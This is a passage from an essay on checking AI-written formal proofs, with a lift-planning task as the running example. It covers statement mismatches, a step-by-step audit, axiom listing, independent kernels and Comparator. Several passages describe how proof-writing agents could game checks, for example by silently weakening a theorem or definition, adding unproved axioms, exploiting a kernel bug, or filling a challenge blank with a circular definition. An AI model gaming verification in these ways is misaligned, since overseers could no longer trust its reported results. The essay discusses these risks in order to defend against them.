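Later releases suggest that gaps between claims and formal statements are common. Four days after OpenAI published hundreds more manuscripts in October 2026, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Xena Project counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's test of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every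 file, but 13 sentences on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

The shortage of qualified readers should be less severe in planning. A system such as LeanPlan uses the same definitions of "plan" and "cost" for every domain, so they need only one careful reading. The Miconic domain file also needs only one reading for all buildings, and a person who knows a particular building can judge the rest of its task without being a mathematician.

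### The unit-distance result and the Connes dispute

Kallel and El Louadi illustrate their argument with two results from OpenAI. On 20 May 2026, the company announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers posted a shorter version of the disproof that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The construction took less than five pages, according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, and the announcement included comments from nine prominent mathematicians. The result entered the literature within weeks.

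One of the August results had a much rougher reception, despite its Lean proof. Alain Connes had conjectured that a certain kind of infinite group can always be recovered from an algebra of operators built from it. The groups must have Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how a group can act on spaces of vectors. They must also satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition, which means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that share the same algebra.

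Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups fail the conjugacy condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique looked machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models who was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record of a specialist who had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

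*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results as of September and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. Only one of the assessments covers the Connes construction, and it is favourable. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different counterexample, a single pair of groups. Zhou found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction has a flaw. Zhou treats a narrower version of the conjecture, about groups called higher-rank lattices, as a separate problem.

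Nobody seems to have reproduced OpenAI's infinite family independently. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, already cites it as the answer to a related question, but the citation doesn't show how closely anyone checked it.

The two cases support the argument less than they first appear to. Any mathematician can understand a question about points one unit apart, so in May the experts only had to check the reasoning. The August critics attacked something the kernel had already checked. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say that the formal statement includes the conjugacy condition and defines it in the standard way. Unless the kernel has a bug, Lean's acceptance of the proof shows that groups with this property exist, regardless of any objections to the lemmas. A specialist would have been more useful for checking the statement's 22 local definitions, such as those of property (T) and the operator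 algebra.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Two of their examples come from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres.

| Mismatch | Example from mathematics | Example with a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | In Flyspeck, an error constant could depend on the packing, but the intended theorem needed one constant for all packings | "Plans cost at most *c* more than the minimum" says very little if *c* can be different for every building |
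| A substitute for the real target | Flyspeck measured density in a finite container, not as a limit | The cost counts actions, but the manager wants to save electricity |
| A locally defined notion | The Connes statement has its own definition of property (T) | A "plan" must also bring the lift back to floor 1 |
| A narrower range of cases | That definition considers only spaces from the same size class in Lean as the group | The theorem covers only passengers with one destination |
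| A condition met by the formal object but not the intended one | The dispute about conjugacy classes | A passenger would accept either of two floors, but the task file lists only one, so the task passes the check |
| A home-made encoding | A statement about computational difficulty rests on its own Turing machines | The task file encodes the lift as variables and actions and leaves out one of the moves |

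An entry in this table need not be an error, so an auditor has to work out each case. The size restriction in the fourth row should be harmless for countable groups, because any space that breaks property (T) contains a small one that also breaks it. In planning, a definition of "plan" that forbids returning to an earlier state is also harmless, because cutting a loop out of a plan never raises its cost, so the minimum cost stays the same.

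Some errors are much more dangerous than others for optimality because the resulting plan still works. Suppose the task file omits the move from floor 2 to floor 3. The lift can still take the passenger there by way of floor 1 or 4, so the minimum cost in the file is 5. The planner returns a plan with that cost and a correct certificate, and the plan works when someone tries it. Neither checking the certificate nor trying the plan reveals that the real lift could have done the job at a cost of 4. The local definition of "plan" in the table has the same effect, because the trip back to floor 1 also raises the minimum to 5.

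Suppose the file omits the requirement that a passenger be aboard the lift before leaving it. The planner finds a plan of cost 2, in which the lift goes to floor 3 and the passenger "leaves" it there while still waiting at floor 2. The mistake becomes obvious as soon as someone runs the plan.

A lower bound proved for the file also holds for the building if every real way of delivering the passenger corresponds to a sequence in the file that costs no more. An auditor should therefore look mainly for anything possible in the building that is impossible or costs more in the file. If the file allows actions that are impossible in the building, the bound still holds, though the plan may not work.

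The same applies to wrong costs. If boarding really costs 1 but the file lists its cost as 3, the planner will report a minimum of 6. Overstating one cost can also change which plan looks best. In a larger building, an overstated cost for one move could make the planner choose a detour and prove it optimal.

### An audit of the lift task

Eigner and colleagues propose a nine-step audit for research results produced by AI. Their steps are general, but a shorter version fits the lift task.

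1. **Write down the question before opening the formal files.** For example: "Can the lift get this passenger from floor 2 to floor 3 in fewer than four operations?" Say what counts as an operation. If "cheapest" could mean either the fewest operations or the least electricity, write down both readings. Eigner and colleagues fix the question at this point so that nobody can replace it later with one that is easier to prove.

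2. **Run the mechanical checks.** A validator should confirm that the plan works and costs 4, and the checker should accept the proof. For a Lean proof, also list the axioms and use a second kernel. If any of this fails, there is no need to read further yet.

3. **Read the formal statement back in plain words.** It should come out as "every sequence of the listed actions that is possible from the initial state and ends with the passenger at the destination costs at least 4". Check that the number equals the plan's cost. Look for conditions in front of the claim, such as the task checks in LeanPlan, and confirm that this task meets them.

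4. **Read the definitions.** Find out what the formal text means by "possible", "ends" and "costs". Actions should follow the STRIPS rules, and the cost should be a plain sum. Look for limits on length or cost, and for extra requirements such as a return to floor 1.

5. **Compare the task with the building.** The lift task has 14 actions: 12 moves between floors, one boarding and one departure. Check that none is missing and none is too expensive. Then check where the lift and the passenger start, and where the passenger wants to go. If there are stairs between floors 2 and 3, the certificate proves only that the *lift* can't do better.

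6. **Try changes with known answers.** Move the passenger to floor 1, add a second passenger and add a fifth floor. The minimum should be 3, 6 and 4. Delete the move from floor 2 to floor 3, and it should rise to 5. Then change the bound in the original certificate from 4 to 5, which the checker must reject because a plan of cost 4 exists.

7. **Record the verdict and who reached it.** Eigner and colleagues use five labels: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided and not proven. If the manager wanted to save electricity and the certificate counts actions, the verdict is "statement changed", even though the proof is valid.

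Eigner and colleagues rank "statement changed" as the most serious fault because readers would mistake the result for an answer to their question. "Proof changed" matters little here, because any valid proof of the bound is enough.

If a building has 200 floors, there are far too many moves to read one by one. The auditor can instead read the single general move action in the PDDL domain file, but then has to trust the program that expands it. If there are 500 passengers, a script should compare the task file with the building's own list of requests, because people are bad at spotting one wrong floor among a thousand. Such errors do occur, as in the public Floortile task that listed an occupied tile as clear.

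Auditors make mistakes too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a review of another of OpenAI's ten results that reported an apparent error in a formula about failures. The reviewers had worked from text that a program had extracted from a PDF, and the program had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it once they saw the original. In planning, the auditor should read the exact file that the checker receives, not a summary or picture of the task.

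### Tools that narrow the audit

Software can't carry out steps 1 and 5 alone, but it can reduce how much a person has to trust. A proof can compile without establishing the intended claim, and this danger is greatest when a language model writes the proof. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), in which language models write proofs about whether real-time programs meet their deadlines, warns that an agent might silently change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproved axiom. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

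Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on. An unfamiliar name in the list means the proof assumes something extra, and a skipped step also shows up there. The list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland found that a one-line theorem about even numbers used two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, although nobody had changed the file. An auditor should therefore check that every axiom is acceptable, not that the list is unchanged.

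A second, independently written kernel protects against bugs in the main one. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof skipped no steps and Lean accepted it, but it relied on a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an older version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the proof because of a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because part of it was ported from the official code. So a second kernel is most useful if it was written separately and the user keeps it up to date.

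A new Lean command rechecks a whole project with the official kernel and can also use four others, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, given a standard theory of sets. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, but the present method doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

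Extra kernels can recheck LeanPlan's theorems, but not the compiled code that finds the plan.

Lean's *Comparator* lets a person read the statement without opening the proof. The user writes or approves a short challenge file containing the theorem with its proof left blank, and someone else supplies a solution file with the proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox so that neither can tamper with the rest of the computer. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition the statement depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The user can also turn on a second checker, nanoda.

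An agent that weakens a definition in its own file will fail, because the definition no longer matches the one in the challenge file. This guarantee holds only if the user controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, where it could have altered the challenge. OpenAI wrote the challenge files it supplied with its August results, so other people still had to read them. A planning user is in a better position because they can write the challenge from the original task before the planner runs.

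Comparator also allows a challenge to leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which creates a loophole. In Lean's example, the solver must say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solver can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Someone who asks for the optimal cost of the lift task could get a similarly useless answer, "the lowest cost of any plan", with a valid proof. To prevent this, the challenge file should state that the cost is 4.

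## The case that a proof must be understood

Someone who has finished the audit knows that every plan for the lift task costs at least 4 and that the task file describes the right lift, but they may still have no idea why a cost of 3 is impossible. People who rely on checkers and audits accept this, because the bound is true whether or not anyone knows the reason. Their critics reply that a proof nobody has understood isn't really a proof, or at least gives people less than they need.

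### Proofs as messages

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as people read and use its proof. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague at a blackboard and writes it up if the colleague finds it plausible. Referees and then a wider audience read it. Readers who believe it put it into their own words, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. Confidence grows at each stage because people have another chance to find an error. Mathematicians also prove some theorems many times, and by 1979 they had more than fifty proofs of one law about prime numbers, at least half a dozen of them by Gauss.

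In the paper, De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification, which then meant writing long formal proofs that a program met its specification. They argued that nobody could really read such a proof, so nobody would retell it or build on it, and people could only believe it blindly or not at all. They called verifications "long and involved but shallow", which also fairly describes a VeriPB log from a blind search.

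Their own examples also show how unreliable readers are. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Later, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group had reached the American answer. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof alone does little to raise confidence in a theorem. But a formal version of the wrong proof would have failed in any sound checker, so the dispute is at least as good an argument for checkers.

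They are more convincing on what readers gain besides confidence. They quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, who held that understanding a proof takes more than checking every deduction. A reader also has to see the ideas that led to this chain of deductions rather than another.

### Surveying the whole proof

Also in 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related question, whether an argument is still a proof if no mathematician has surveyed all of it. A surveyable proof is one that a person can take in and check from beginning to end. He was writing about the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any map. Appel and Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand configurations. The philosophers who took up the question also argued about whether the computer's work was more like a proof or an experiment,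 a distinction that Secco and Pereira (2017) trace to Wittgenstein.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that in 1978 Haken separated the formal proof, which the computer could print on perhaps 30,000 pages that nobody wanted to see, from the demonstration that people read. People had devised the strategy and could explain it, and the computer did the tedious part. With the five-line invariant for the lift task, a person and VeriPB divide the work in the same way.

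Many newer proofs have no such demonstration. Yu mentions a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples with a certificate of roughly 200 terabytes, and another result with a certificate of 2 petabytes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture expands to hundreds of millions of small steps, so a person who read 1,000 an hour would need more than a working lifetime to read them all.

Yu proposes a "Human Understandability" axiom as a remedy. Each verifier, whether a person or a program, has limits on time and effort and on how much loss of meaning it can accept. The axiom requires every proof to have a simplified version that stays within these limits and that the verifier accepts. One suggested method is to replace deep parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the hidden text. Someone who read a lift certificate in this form would see a few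 states and a row of codes. They could be sure that nobody had tampered with the hidden parts, but they would be no closer to knowing why 3 is impossible. Yu admits that there is no standard measure of lost meaning and that some proofs may have no suitable short version, so the axiom is more of a goal than a method.

### An unread proof of 166 pages

These worries became much less hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a machine-made proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, with a written account and a Lean version. Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the 166-page text in 88 hours and that nobody had yet publicly claimed to have read all of it.

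NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the text doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

Gamburd sees a large difference between an unread proof and an unreadable one. People can presumably still read the 166 pages, but Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that the checker accepts, regardless of legibility. AI help doesn't have to make a proof obscure, though. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI on the same problem, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

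Even someone who read all 166 pages would not have read the proof that Lean checked. A small example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how far a written proof and its Lean version can differ. They gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the proof compiled. Lean therefore confirmed the claim but not the argument they had supplied. In the fluid proof, one written estimate requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five, so a reader could understand the written argument even though no checker has confirmed it.

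DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, returned to the subject after OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts in October. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that a checked but unreadable proof transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and doesn't function as a proof. Even if the formal statement and the checker were perfect, they would ask "So what?" They value proofs for the techniques that other people can take from them, and sometimes for the way they fail. By Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside it. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they worked out which solids the proof applied to.

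The essay predicts that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. That already looks wrong, because several checkers have now accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The essay's point about the single bit is better, but how much it matters depends on who is asking. One bit is almost useless to a mathematician who wants new techniques, but it is a complete answer for a building manager who asks whether the lift can do the job for less than 4.

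### Conviction without any explanation

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof is designed to convince a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985.

In a standard example, the prover knows how to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. In each round the prover swaps the three colours around at random, writes each node's colour on a card and seals each card in an envelope. The verifier picks a link at random and opens the envelopes at its two ends, which should contain different colours. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one link must fail this check. With 100 links, each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching a cheating prover, and the chance of missing one after 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. An honest prover reveals nothing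 about the colouring itself, because the verifier sees only random pairs of different colours, which anyone could have made up.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the same method works for any claim that has a certificate a program can check quickly, because any such claim can be turned into a colouring problem. One example is the claim that there is a certificate of at most a million lines proving a particular timetable optimal. A planning company could convince a building manager of this without revealing the certificate. The manager would then have excellent grounds for believing that the timetable is optimal, but no way to find out why.

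So a person can verify that a plan is optimal without learning anything about why it is. Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, a patient person can read an ordinary optimality certificate and may find the reason in it. But a manager who files the certificate away unread knows no more about the reason than one who received a zero-knowledge proof. If the manager with the zero-knowledge proof lacks something important, so does the manager with the unread certificate.

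### What understanding adds for someone acting on a plan

None of these critics writes about planning, and much of what they value in a proof, such as new techniques, is of little use to someone running a lift. But such a person might want to understand the proof for other reasons, one of which is to notice when the model has left something out. Suppose the building has 200 floors, so the task has 39,802 actions. Someone who understands the five-line invariant knows that the bound depends on four necessary steps: the lift arrives at floor 2, the passenger boards, the lift arrives at floor 3, and the passenger leaves. Only 400 of the actions do any of these. Even if the other 39,402 moves were not counted, the minimum would still be 4. An auditor who knows this can concentrate on those 400 actions, and on anything missing from the file that would make one of the four steps unnecessary, such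 as a second lift already standing at floor 2.

A program could do part of this by setting groups of costs to zero, solving the task again and reporting which groups affect the answer. This works for everything in the file, but it can't reveal a lift that someone left out. A person who knows the building could notice the second lift even without reading the proof. Understanding the proof mainly helps them know where to look.

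Understanding a proof may also make people less careless. De Millo and colleagues warn of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe that a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive. Their example is the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. A manager with a proof of optimality might similarly stop checking whether passengers arrive. Someone who knows what the proof assumes is less likely to make this mistake, though a short list of the assumptions would probably help almost as much.

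Understanding a proof may also let a person tell whether the plan still holds when the task changes. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to believe that a verification would carry over even to a program that differed by one line. Likewise, a certificate for a four-floor building doesn't cover a five-floor one, while someone who understands the five lines sees immediately that the extra floor makes no difference. A machine could instead solve and check the new task, which is clearly the better method for small tasks, since people make mistakes. It is less attractive for large ones, because planning and checking may take hours and a person beside a broken lift may have to decide sooner.

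A theorem about the whole domain, such as LeanPlan's, covers every building that passes the task checks, so only a change in the rules requires a new proof. Suppose the owner installs a double-deck lift, which can serve two neighbouring floors in one move. LeanPlan's formula counts one move for each floor still to visit, so a step in the proof now fails. A person who understands the proof can find that step and repair it by counting half a move for each floor. A machine may well manage this too, probably in about an hour, so in this case understanding saves little time.

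The machine also can't recheck the bound until someone has described the change formally. People often have to judge whether a change matters before anyone has written it down, or choose between designs that exist only as sketches. In those cases, a person who knows why the bound holds has an advantage.

Finally, someone has to answer for the choice of plan. For example, the two passengers waiting at floors 2 and 4 both want to go to floor 3. The lift can fetch either first, and both plans have a cost of 7. If the passenger at floor 4 complains about coming second, the proof of optimality doesn't justify that order, because the other order is also optimal. A machine can calculate that the costs are equal, but a person has to decide whether it was fair to make this passenger wait.

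DeMillo and Lipton suggest testing AI companies that announce theorems by having them send someone to a meeting of mathematicians to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer unexpected questions. It seems reasonable to expect much the same of whoever approves a timetable. But most questions would be about the goal, the costs and what the model leaves out, and the approver could answer those after auditing the statement. They would need the proof itself only if someone who distrusts the software asked whether there really is no cheaper timetable. The five lines might persuade that person, but hearing that the checker accepted the proof probably wouldn't.

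This is a weaker requirement than the one the critics set for mathematics. De Millo and colleagues themselves accept that people "must plunge into activities that they do not understand", and that engineers still build reliable bridges.

### Understanding the planner

A person can understand why a plan is optimal and know nothing about the planner that found it. Suppose a learned planner always sends the lift to floor 2 first. In the lift task that is the right move, so the planner returns the plan of cost 4, and a separate program can prove it optimal. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the planner would go to floor 2 first in any task. If the passenger is on floor 4 instead, the planner still sends the lift to floor 2 before floor 4 and returns a plan of cost 5, although a plan of cost 4 exists.

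No valid certificate exists for that second plan, so a user who insists on certificates won't accept it as optimal. For this purpose the planner can remain a black box, as McConnell and colleagues argued. But someone deciding whether to install the planner wants to know how often it will fail to produce a certified plan, and a proof about one plan doesn't show that. They have to test the planner on many tasks or examine how it works.

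Understanding the planner doesn't guarantee understanding the bound either. Blind search is one of the simplest algorithms in the field, but its certificates don't explain the bound.

LeanPlan narrows the gap, because its theorem is about the heuristic that the planner uses. A person who understands the formula and its proof knows how the planner estimates costs in every building the theorem covers, and knows that any plan it returns there is optimal. They don't know how the language model produced the formula, or whether the search will finish in time.

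DeMillo and Lipton object that a checked proof cannot show why its author chose a particular path. Gamburd quotes a similar remark by Poincaré, that to understand a theory one must know the reasons that led to it, and not just that the route is clear. Both objections conflate why a result is true with how someone found it. The two belong together for a mathematician learning the craft, but they are separate for someone using a planner, because the lift formula would be a good explanation of the bound even if a model had found it by luck.

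### The formalists' replies

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper that same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it reached some wrong conclusions about verification. He thinks it compared a reasonable kind of engineering that ignores verification with an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

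Some of the paper's predictions have also turned out to be wrong. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. Checkers now routinely verify proofs far longer than any the paper discussed. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in that proof one day after its release, for reasons that didn't require anyone to follow the argument.

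There was still a social process, but it focused on checking the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, outsiders contributed checkers in different programming languages, and experts had already vetted the statement being proved. As a source of confidence, this is a good substitute for what De Millo and colleagues wanted from readers, but it doesn't spread any ideas from the proof.

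Formalists can reply that understanding may come later. Two days after the release, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems. It was far from a full explanation, since it reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and proved none of them outright. But readers could start on it knowing the theorem was true, without risking years on a false proof.

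People can also test how a proof works without reading every step. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) tested a difficult proof about chains of quantum particles by carrying out its central construction numerically on chains of up to 32 particles. The construction worked as the proof required. For the weakest interactions they tried, the probability that the proof bounds from below was about a million to ten million times the bound. They think such tests could become important as AI writes more proofs. A similar test for the lift formula would compare its values with the true minimum costs in many small buildings. It would soon show that the formula is too low when two passengers want to swap floors, which is more than a person learns from the checker accepting the proof.

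The formalists' best example is a theorem that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, proved with Dustin Clausen. Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had small doubts about it. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a computer check. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, had worried that after a year or two everyone would say they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced in July that the proof was finished. The team made only minor corrections and verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it.

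So Scholze, who understood the proof best, had doubts about it, and people who understood it less well removed them. This makes it hard to maintain that only understanding can justify belief in a theorem. But the team had Scholze's written argument and a detailed outline to follow, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the jungle of the proof. A user who receives a blind-search certificate has no such outline.

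The team also had a theorem that other mathematicians wanted to use. Nobody will spend a year and a half on the certificate for one lift timetable, or write a 265-page guide to it. De Millo and colleagues observed that people read someone else's verification only if they hope to get something from it, and a certificate for a single task gives them little. A heuristic and its proof can be used for every building in the domain, so the time spent understanding them is much easier to justify if the proof is short enough to read.

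## Whether machine proofs can be made short enough to read

The objection to unread proofs would be much weaker if a computer could always produce a short version. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) calls a formal proof readable if a person can understand it as easily as an informal one, and says that part of the promise of Lean's current version is a readable proof of every correct theorem. It is almost certainly impossible to give a readable proof of optimality for every optimal plan, though many planning tasks do have short proofs.

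### Some optimal plans have no short proof

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a STRIPS task has a plan with at most a given number of actions. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one in PSPACE into which a program can quickly translate every other PSPACE problem. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Here "limited", "short" and "quickly" mean that the memory, proof length or time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

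If every optimal plan had a short, quickly checkable proof of optimality, NP and PSPACE would be the same:

1. Take any task and any number *k*, and add one action that reaches the goal from anywhere at a cost of *k*. In a lift task, this could be a porter who delivers everyone for a fixed fee.
2. Hiring the porter is a plan of cost *k*. It is optimal exactly when the original task has no plan below *k*, because any cheaper plan has to do without the porter.
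3. So a short proof that this plan is optimal also proves that the original task has no plan below *k*. If such a proof always exists, the problem "is there no plan below *k*?" is in NP.
4. That problem is PSPACE-complete too, since swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change how much memory a program needs. Every PSPACE problem would therefore be in NP.
5. Every NP problem is already in PSPACE, because a program can try all the possible short proofs one after another in the same memory.

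Most computer scientists believe that NP and PSPACE differ. If they do, then in any proof format some optimal plans have no short proof of optimality. The porter example shows that this can be true even of a plan with a single action.

The argument doesn't identify the hard tasks, and they may be rare in practice. A proof can also count as "short" and still be too long to read. If the number of lines grows with the cube of the number of passengers, a proof for 500 passengers could have 125 million lines.

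Bylander's result doesn't apply to lift tasks, because carrying passengers one at a time takes at most four actions per passenger, so a short plan always exists. But a similar limit applies. Draw an arrow from each passenger's floor to their destination, and suppose the lift starts at a floor nobody needs. If the arrows form no loops, the lift can visit every floor once, in an order that follows the arrows. Otherwise it has to visit some floors twice, and the minimum number of repeat visits is the size of the smallest set of floors that includes at least one from every loop. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this number is NP-hard to find. If every optimal lift plan had a short proof of optimality, every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short proof too, which most computer scientists also consider unlikely.

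Some buildings can still be easy. Suppose three pairs of passengers want to swap floors, and the pairs have no floors in common. When the lift first reaches one of a pair's floors, the passenger going there is still waiting at the other, so the lift has to come back. Each pair therefore needs at least three moves, which makes nine in total. With six boardings and six departures, every plan has at least 21 actions.

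A manager who can accept a plan somewhat longer than the minimum can also rely on a short proof. The lift can always go round its floors twice, collecting passengers the first time and delivering them the second. This plan is never longer than one and a half times the value of LeanPlan's formula, so the short argument behind the formula proves that the plan is within 50% of optimal in every building.

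### How much of the length is repetition

Task difficulty can't explain why machine proofs of ordinary theorems are so long. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) investigated whether the length is related to how well the proofs reuse their own steps.

Suppose a proof uses the same 20-step argument three times and has 10 other steps. Written out in full, it has 70 steps. Proving the argument once, naming it and reusing it saves 40 steps and adds four steps of overhead in Aryal's accounting, which leaves 34. This compresses the proof by about one bit, since each bit stands for a halving. Naming an argument that the proof uses only once makes the proof longer.

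In principle, naming claims can make a proof vastly shorter. Aryal recalls an inference that the logician George Boolos published in 1984. Its proof takes a few pages with named claims but wouldn't fit in the physical universe without them.

To measure real proofs, Aryal's program first expands every named claim, so that each use has its own copy. It then finds the repeated pieces and works out how much the proof would shrink if every piece worth naming had a name. Finally, it calculates how much of this saving the author's own claims achieve, ignoring those that only add length. The comparison covered about 143,000 human-written proofs from mathlib and 26,000 machine-written ones from a random sample of OpenAI's projects, along with some smaller collections:

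| Collection | Share of available compression achieved | The same, for proofs that call no automation | Proofs that are longer with their named claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Two human research efforts | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Automation explains part of the gap. Commands such as `omega`, which settles arithmetic questions, generate long, repetitive proofs, and an author can't name a piece inside one. OpenAI's proofs use such commands about five times as often as mathlib's. Leaving out the proofs that use them narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Mathlib's polish doesn't explain the rest, because the human research projects do about as well as mathlib when those proofs are left out. Proof size doesn't explain it either, since mathlib does better in every size group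 from 30 steps up.

Aryal also checked the measurements against theorems they had to satisfy. One check at first failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the program. After further corrections, it passes for all of them.

So language models organise proofs worse than people, but fixing this wouldn't make the proofs readable. Aryal's averages imply that dropping the useless claims and naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten an OpenAI proof by only about 10%. The method misses one important way to shorten a proof, because it counts two pieces as repeats only if they are identical. A mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to different cases. In a 200-floor building, one lemma about moves could replace 39,800 separate arguments, none of which Aryal's method would count as repeats.

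### Deleting unused steps

The simplest way to shorten a solver's proof is to start from its last line, mark the lines it depends on, then the lines those depend on, and so on, and delete the rest. In the earlier cutting-planes proof of *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, for example, a solver might first add two of the three constraints, *y* + *z* ≥ 1 and *x* + *z* ≥ 1, to get *x* + *y* + 2*z* ≥ 2, and then never use the result. A trimming program would delete *x* + *y* + 2*z* ≥ 2 because the final line doesn't depend on it.

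Trimming can't shorten the lift task's blind-search certificate. The certificate lists individual states, so it has to include every state that is reachable for less than the cost of the plan. None of its eight entries can be removed, including those for floor 4, which look unnecessary. The lift can reach floor 4 with the passenger aboard at a cost of 3, and the invariant would fail without an entry for that state.

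Machine-written Lean proofs often contain more waste than human-written ones. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that deletes unused facts and tries shorter commands wherever a proof settles a goal, keeping only the changes that Lean accepts. It removed 19.7% of the tokens from one set of machine-written competition proofs, and 27.5% when it ran repeatedly until nothing changed. It removed only 0.27% from a sample of mathlib, a library written mostly by people. On competition proofs by three other AI systems, it removed between 0.3% and 2.6%, so the amount of waste depends a good deal on which system wrote the proof. Bourigault doesn't claim that the trimmed proofs are easier for people to read.

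### Lemmas and abstractions

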